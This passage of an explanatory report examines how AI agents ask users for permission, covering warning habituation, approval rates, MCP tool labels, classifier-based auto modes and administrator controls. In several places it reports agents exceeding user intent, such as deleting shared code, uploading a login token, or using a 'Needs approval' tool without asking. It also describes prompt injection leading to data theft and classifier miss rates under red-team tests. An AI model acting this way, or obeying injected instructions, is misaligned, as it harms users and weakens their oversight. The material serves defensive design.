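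Participants answered in a private room with nothing else to finish, so they might have refused far fewer requests in the middle of a game. Still, the result suggests that people do care. The study collected 27 million data points, more than 100,000 per person per day, which is too many for a phone to prompt the user every time.

### Warnings that people obey

The results for browser warnings are more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, examines how people responded to more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection to a website is secure, and 70% of Chrome's.

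The two browsers warned about the same kinds of danger, so the gap between them suggests that design matters a lot, though their users may also have differed. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning with visual cues that steer people towards the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it in ordinary use rose from 37% to 62%.

How often a warning is wrong probably also affects whether people obey it. An SSL warning often appears because a site's owner has set up its security certificate badly, and someone who continues usually comes to no harm. A malware warning is much less likely to be a false alarm. In both browsers, people obeyed malware and phishing warnings more often than SSL warnings. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit how many warnings people see.

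An agent's approval prompt has most of the disadvantages of the SSL warning. It usually concerns a harmless call, and it can appear dozens of times a day. Refusing a tool call is also more disruptive than leaving a suspicious website, because it may stop work the person asked for, while a website can often be replaced by another.

### Approval rates and mistakes in coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August.

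These approval rates count correct and mistaken approvals together, so they don't measure how well people review. Most of the commands a coding agent proposes are routine, and approving them is the right decision. Identifying the mistaken approvals requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, and the rest approved it.

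The testers also became less careful during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call such a decline habituation when it comes from seeing the same kind of message repeatedly. Some of the drop could have another cause, since testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts.

The 13.6% may be too low for people working on their own projects. The testers had none of their own files at stake and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to make manual review look ineffective. But even if ordinary users did three times as well, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

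The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A person can dislike a safe plan, so the difference between the rejection rates for plans and permission prompts doesn't prove that people neglect the prompts. It does suggest that they are willing to refuse when asked about what they want done.

Many people also reduce the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands. Many of those rules covered any code in a language such as Python, which is close to approving anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In those sessions, a label on delete_contact can't trigger a prompt for a person to review the action.

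People auto-approve more actions as they gain experience. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them seem to watch the work instead of answering prompts. The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so part of the increase in auto-approval may come from people changing the settings to suit a preference they already had.

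A person watching an agent may notice an irreversible action too late to stop it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents and file systems, examined 290 reports of problems and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some of the users in those 80 reports had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### What developers say they check

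Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

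Developers probably overstate how carefully they review prompts, but their answers about what catches their attention are still useful. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Two thirds were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Developers therefore already judge requests partly by whether they are read-only, which is what readOnlyHint indicates, and a host that skips prompts for read-only tools removes the prompts they are least inclined to refuse.

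Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions closely before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

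Of the developers, 21% often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely, while 36% often did so for requests to use the internet, an outside service or a connected tool. A call to delete_contact on the address-book company's server would fall into the second category. Deleting a contact also leaves no trace in the code, which these developers review carefully.

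Developers who know about the risks don't seem to review actions more closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make anyone careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the gap. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that warning people about agents will make them read prompts.

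Developers who inspect the line-by-line changes in an agent's code less often approved destructive commands or access to sensitive files without careful review.

### How the number of prompts changes the odds

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls. Five would do harm, and 800 of the harmless ones only read data. If the host prompts the user about every call, one prompt in 200 concerns a harmful call. If the host skips those 800 calls because their tools have accurate read-only labels, the user sees 200 prompts, which still include all five harmful calls, or one in 40.

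If five of 1,000 calls are harmful, a perfect reviewer who saw every call would approve 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who refused five harmless calls and allowed all five harmful ones would have the same approval rate. An approval rate like Anthropic's 97% could therefore come from excellent review or useless review.

Now suppose that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. As an illustration only, we can borrow two numbers from Anthropic's experiment and assume the user catches 5% of harmful calls when the host asks about every call, and 17% when it doesn't ask about reads. With 60 harmful calls in a year, the user would catch three in the first case and about ten in the second. The labels would more than triple the number of harmful calls the user stops, though most would still get through.

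The labels can help even if some are wrong. If two of the five harmful calls each month went to tools falsely labelled read-only, the user would see 36 harmful calls a year and catch about six, still twice as many as with a prompt for every call. With these numbers, the labels would help as long as at least 30% of harmful calls still produced a prompt.

The result is the opposite for a careful user. Someone who catches 80% of the harmful calls they are prompted about, however many prompts they see, would stop 48 a year if the host showed a prompt for every call, but only about 29 with the same false labels. False read-only labels therefore harm careful users most.

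By Yao and colleagues' estimates, a cautious default for unlabelled tools would put many more destructive calls in front of a person but also produce far more prompts for harmless tools. If the extra prompts made people much less attentive, some of the benefit would be lost. Accurate labels on harmless tools would prevent that loss by avoiding unnecessary prompts.

All of this assumes that fewer prompts make people more careful, and the closest experiment doesn't support that. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. In another group of 44,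 a language model let eight harmless actions through without a prompt, so each person saw only ten prompts.

Removing the harmless prompts raised the share of prompts that concerned an overreaching action from 39% to 70%. But people who saw only the remaining prompts approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% for people who saw every prompt. The first group also seems to have spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, although that may only be because the removed prompts were the easy ones.

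The experiment doesn't closely resemble a busy month with an agent. Eighteen prompts may be too few for people to stop reading them, and an agent that oversteps in seven of 18 actions gives its user good reason to stay alert. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which more than 80% of each group approved and many people would consider helpful. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a label or filter cuts hundreds of prompts to a few dozen and harmful calls are rare. Until someone does, the safest claim is that accurate read-only labels save time without hiding harmful calls. It is plausible but unproven that they also lead people to review the remaining prompts more carefully.

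Users can't always tell which prompts a host has removed. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes used it without asking, for example to create an email draft. Someone who had chosen that setting would reasonably assume that Claude hadn't used the tool if no prompt had appeared.

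### What the prompt shows

Even an attentive user can decide only from what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 volunteers. Each person saw one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Neither the final request nor an accurate label on the sending tool would show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

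| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

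The last version stated in plain words that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the user to judge whether that was allowed. The improvement over the full log is uncertain, because only 20 people saw each version and the margin of error includes zero. The drop from the short description to the full log is larger, at 22.5 percentage points. With each of the two detailed versions, people still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

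Detailed prompts also take time. At 33.2 seconds each, the 1,000 prompts in the invented month would take more than nine hours, and the 200 that remain if the host skips prompts for reads would take just under two. A host that wants people to read such detailed prompts has to show them rarely, and accurate labels on harmless tools are one way to do that. With detailed prompts, users would also refuse 14.2% of harmless calls instead of 8.3%. The higher rate would apply to almost every prompt in real use, where unsafe requests are far rarer than in the experiment.

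Showing the exact inputs isn't always enough, because a command's effect can depend on what is already on the computer. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an agent proposes the same command to clear out old build files and rebuild the software in two projects. The command is safe in one project and harmful in the other. Language models that judged only the text of such commands blocked both the harmful ones and their harmless counterparts. A person who sees only the text would have the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One example is a request to run a routine-looking setup script, where approving the request allows any code in the script to run.

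Effect labels could fill a small part of this gap. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote that no client showed annotations in approval prompts, and they called this use of labels "largely unexploited". Some hosts may have started showing them since, but there seems to be no later survey.

A note such as "may delete data" would be useful in a prompt because most developers say they look harder at deletions. It would help most when the tool's name doesn't suggest deletion, as with sync_contacts. But a host should be selective about which labels it displays. Gemini CLI asks about every MCP call, so displaying a false read-only label could reassure a user who might otherwise have refused. A destructive label is safer to show because a tool's author has little to gain by exaggerating the danger.

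The host should also show the warning only when the tool's author has labelled it destructive. Many tools count as destructive only because they have no label. If the warning appeared on those too, people would learn that it usually means nothing, as they may have done with SSL warnings.

For delete_contact, the most useful information is the contact's name, which isn't in the label. The call may identify the contact only by a number, and a user who sees "contact 4471" can't tell whose entry would be deleted. The address-book company's server has the name and could show it through an elicitation request before deleting anything. If the host doesn't support elicitation, it could look up the entry with search_contacts first and put the name in its own prompt.

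## Deciding by call, session or administrator instead of by tool label

The developer of delete_contact sets its label before anyone connects the tool, so the label can't reflect which contact the agent is about to delete, what the agent read earlier, or how strict the user's employer is. Some products now use one or more of these factors to determine whether to ask for approval.

### What a fixed label leaves out

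The command git push sends a programmer's changes to a repository, which is a stored copy of a project. Pushing the day's work to a company's private repository is routine for an agent, but the same command could publish the company's source code if the repository is public. Anthropic points out that the destination of the push is what matters. The agent runs both pushes through the same shell tool, so any label on the tool would apply equally to both.

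Other tools are harmless until the user connects something else. Model Context Protocol gives the example of search_emails. An assistant with only this tool can find a private message and show it to the user. If the user also connects a tool that posts to a public forum, the assistant could post the same message there, even though the read-only label on search_emails is still correct.

Organisations also tolerate different risks. Software companies often test new code on a staging system, a working copy of the product that customers don't use. A sample rule in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* lets Claude Code release code to staging because the system is isolated and resets every night. A hospital that tests its software on real patient records might want a person to approve every release, even if it uses the same tool with the same inputs.

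### Rules that check the inputs

The simplest way to decide call by call is to compare the inputs with a pattern. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule for every command that starts with "git push". Claude Code then shows a prompt whenever the agent tries to push, even if a model is reviewing most other actions. A "deny" rule blocks the command. The user can also tell Claude not to push until they have reviewed the code, but Claude Code doesn't save this as a rule, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

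OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a similar control for businesses. An administrator can restrict the "to" field of a send_email tool to addresses at approved domains, or let the agent share files only within the company. ChatGPT receives the restriction before it makes a call, so it can explain the problem and help the user change the request. The control doesn't add a human review, so nobody can approve an exception when the agent tries to email an address outside the approved domains.

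Anyone can read these rules and predict what they will do, but they work only if the risk is clear from an input. It often is from an email address but not from a bare contact number, so a rule for delete_contact could only require review of every deletion or none. The "git push" rule has the same weakness, because it interrupts routine pushes as well as dangerous ones.

### Models that judge each call

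A classifier here is a language model that reads a proposed call and decides whether to allow it. Claude Code and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, both use one in their auto modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, both products apply the user's specific rules first. They then let most reads and edits within the project go ahead, and send nearly everything else to the classifier.

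Both classifiers work in two stages. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow or block the call. If it decides to block, the second stage reasons through the call more carefully and can overrule the block.

| | Claude Code | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier reads | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions | The user's messages and selected parts of the agent's tool calls |
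| What it doesn't read | The agent's own explanations and the results of tool calls | The results of tool calls and, by default, the inputs to MCP tools |
| What comes out | Allow or block, usually without a written reason | Allow, or block with a reason |
| When the user gets a prompt | When a rule requires it, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | When a rule requires it, or after 3 blocks or 2 classifier failures in a row |
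| Error rates the maker publishes | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked, 17% of real overreaching actions missed | None |

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. Without those results, the classifier can't always tell whether a call matches the user's request. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to delete their former landlord's entry, and the agent looks up the contact and calls delete_contact on number 4471. The classifier receives the request and the number, but not the search result that connects them. A user who saw the landlord's name in an approval prompt could quickly tell whether it was the right contact.

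In both products, when the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task, normally without a prompt to the user. Claude Code also notifies the user, who can open a list of recent refusals and retry the action with manual approval.

Qwen Code is much stricter with MCP tools. By default, its classifier sees only the tool's name, which keeps passwords and long documents out of the check but leaves the classifier with little information. Most of these calls are blocked. Only built-in tools can be on the list of safe tools that skip the classifier, so search_contacts must go through it even with a read-only label. A user who trusts the tool can write a rule that allows it by name, and its calls then skip the classifier. For many MCP tools, the user therefore makes one decision about the whole tool, even though the system was meant to judge each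 call.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The 17% represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

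In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, which didn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage therefore lets more dangerous actions through in order to block fewer harmless ones.

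If five in 1,000 calls are harmful, as in the earlier example, a classifier with Anthropic's error rates would stop about four of them and wrongly block about four harmless calls. A person who caught 80% of harmful calls would also stop about four, but would have to stay that accurate through hundreds of prompts.

Most people don't seem to be that careful. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89.0%. The classifier also blocked all but six of the commands that the testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

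Those commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than the 52 real cases. The AI safety company Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which auto mode failed to block 81% of overreaching actions. Error rates seem to depend heavily on which actions a test includes, so the 17% may not apply to a company with very different work.

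Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. But it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team plans in August 2026. In October, it announced the same change for new sessions in most Claude apps. For many people, labeling delete_contact as destructive may therefore no longer guarantee an approval prompt.

The label may still matter in these apps. According to *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a third-party training page, when connector tools are set to "Always allow" in Claude's automatic mode, read-only tools run immediately, but Claude decides whether tools that write or delete can run. If this is accurate, the label now determines whether a model checks the call, and a person may not see the call either way.

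### Asking more often after the agent reads untrusted content

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent can mistake instructions in a stranger's email or web page for instructions from its user, so an agent with all three abilities might read private data and send it to that stranger.

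People often connect servers from several developers, so the developer of one tool can't know whether the agent has all three abilities. The search_emails tool provides two of them, since an inbox contains both private messages and text written by strangers. A tool that sends messages would add the third.

Model Context Protocol quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed a rule for the whole session. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the host would block any action that could send data out, or ask the user to approve it. For example, an assistant might send a colleague meeting notes without asking. After it reads a web page, the host would ask before every outgoing message, although the messaging tool and its label haven't changed.

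To apply the rule, the host needs data on which tools return untrusted content and which can send data out. To detect when all three abilities are present, it also needs data on which tools read private data. MCP's four hints don't provide this information. The closest is openWorldHint, but it doesn't distinguish receiving from sending, so a web search and a tool that posts messages can have the same value. The proposed trust and sensitivity annotations would provide some of the missing information.

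Like the proposed mark for sensitive data, a warning about untrusted content would be fairly safe to accept from an unknown server. Tools without the warning are harder to handle. MCP's default is to treat unlabelled tools as open-world, so a cautious host would consider the session exposed to untrusted content after the first call to any of them. Many agents also read email or web pages in almost every session, so the rule could soon mean a prompt before every outgoing message. That would still be far fewer prompts than asking about every call, and they would appear where private data could leave.

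No major host seems to have documented a rule like this for human approval. Claude Code does something similar for network connections made by commands in its sandbox, but a classifier model does the checking instead of a person. Once the classifier approves a connection to a site, the approval lasts until new content enters the conversation, whether or not that content comes from a trusted source. The classifier then checks the site again. Claude Code also scans tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious, but Anthropic doesn't describe any change in which actions need the user's approval.

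### What administrators can decide

Business versions of Claude and ChatGPT let administrators make some of these decisions for everyone in the organisation. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", either individually or by category, such as read-only tools or tools that write and delete. Employees can't override the setting. A company could, for example, let Claude search email but not send it.

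ChatGPT has separate settings for which actions are available and when it asks before acting. An administrator can enable an app's read actions, its write actions or individual actions. ChatGPT can be set to ask before every action, only before writes, only before important or sensitive actions, or even less often. These controls don't apply directly to Codex, so a company that blocks delete_contact in ChatGPT has to restrict it separately in Codex.

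Administrators also choose what happens when a developer adds new actions to an app. ChatGPT can enable them all, enable only those that read, or disable them until an administrator has reviewed them. With the last option, the administrator's review comes after the directory has accepted the app but before any employee can use the new actions. It could catch a delete_contact tool that OpenAI's reviewers might never have seen because the address-book company added it after its plugin was approved.

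Both companies therefore group actions only by whether they read or write. Adding a contact and deleting one are in the same group, so an administrator who wants to treat them differently has to set each tool separately. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a similar division into "interactive" and "read-only" functions, with an "Always allow" switch for each one. For these broad controls, a correct readOnlyHint is much more useful than a correct destructiveHint.

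The read-only label has an even more direct effect in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, unless an owner allows it, employees can't permanently approve a connector's write tools and have to approve them again for each task. Tools that the connector labels read-only are exempt. Most custom connectors don't label their read-only tools, so Cowork applies the restriction to all their tools. If the address-book company's server were one of these connectors, its developers could spare every employee the prompts for search_contacts by labeling that tool read-only.

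GitHub lets people make the choice on its MCP server, which has a read-only mode that offers only tools for reading. Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that about 17% of users had turned it on, and called it the closest thing in production to letting users filter tools by their annotations. Because the server doesn't offer the other tools in this mode, it works even in a host that doesn't ask for approval. But the agent can't make any changes, even ones the user wants. The 17% figure suggests that a sizeable minority of users accept this, though it doesn't separate those who chose the mode from those whose employer required it.

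### Whether labels are still worth having

A host can read a label instantly, while Qwen Code's classifier adds about 0.3 seconds for a quick decision and three to five seconds for a careful one. A host that follows a simple rule will also treat the same label the same way every time. Outsiders can check labels without running any tools, as Trofimov and Novikov did when they counted them, but nobody could list a classifier's future decisions in the same way.

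Labels are also useful for each of the alternatives. A host can use them to identify which calls don't need a classifier, when a session has become riskier, and which tools an administrator has blocked. Model Context Protocol argues that even imperfect labels can help a system that combines them with other evidence.

The case against labels is that they describe the tool, when the danger often lies in how the agent uses it. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. An accurate label on a shell would have helped only by triggering an approval prompt before nearly every command. A classifier can judge the command itself, and it doesn't depend on the tool's author to label the tool honestly.

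But when a classifier model decides, the reasons are harder to check. Most Claude Code sessions give only the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier" as the reason for a block. Qwen Code gives a written reason, but a model's explanation may not show what led to its decision. When a classifier allows a harmful call, the user may not know that it made a decision.

Anthropic lets users print the rules its classifier applies, so they can inspect the policy even if they can't see how the model applied it to a particular call. The policy also changes with the software. Auto mode once blocked all direct pushes to a project's main branch but now allows them by default unless something else about the push breaks a rule. A user who relied on the old behaviour would need to notice the change and write an "ask" rule.

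Classifiers seem most useful for tools like a shell. The case for a label is stronger for delete_contact, which does only one thing, always permanently. Anthropic's directory requires developers to put reading and writing in separate tools, which makes more tools suitable for labels.

Claude Code also has a label that works alongside its classifier. A server's author can label a tool as requiring user interaction, and Claude Code will then prompt the user even in auto mode or after the user has approved the tool. The address-book company could add this label to delete_contact today, but the label is Anthropic's own addition to MCP, so other hosts may ignore it.
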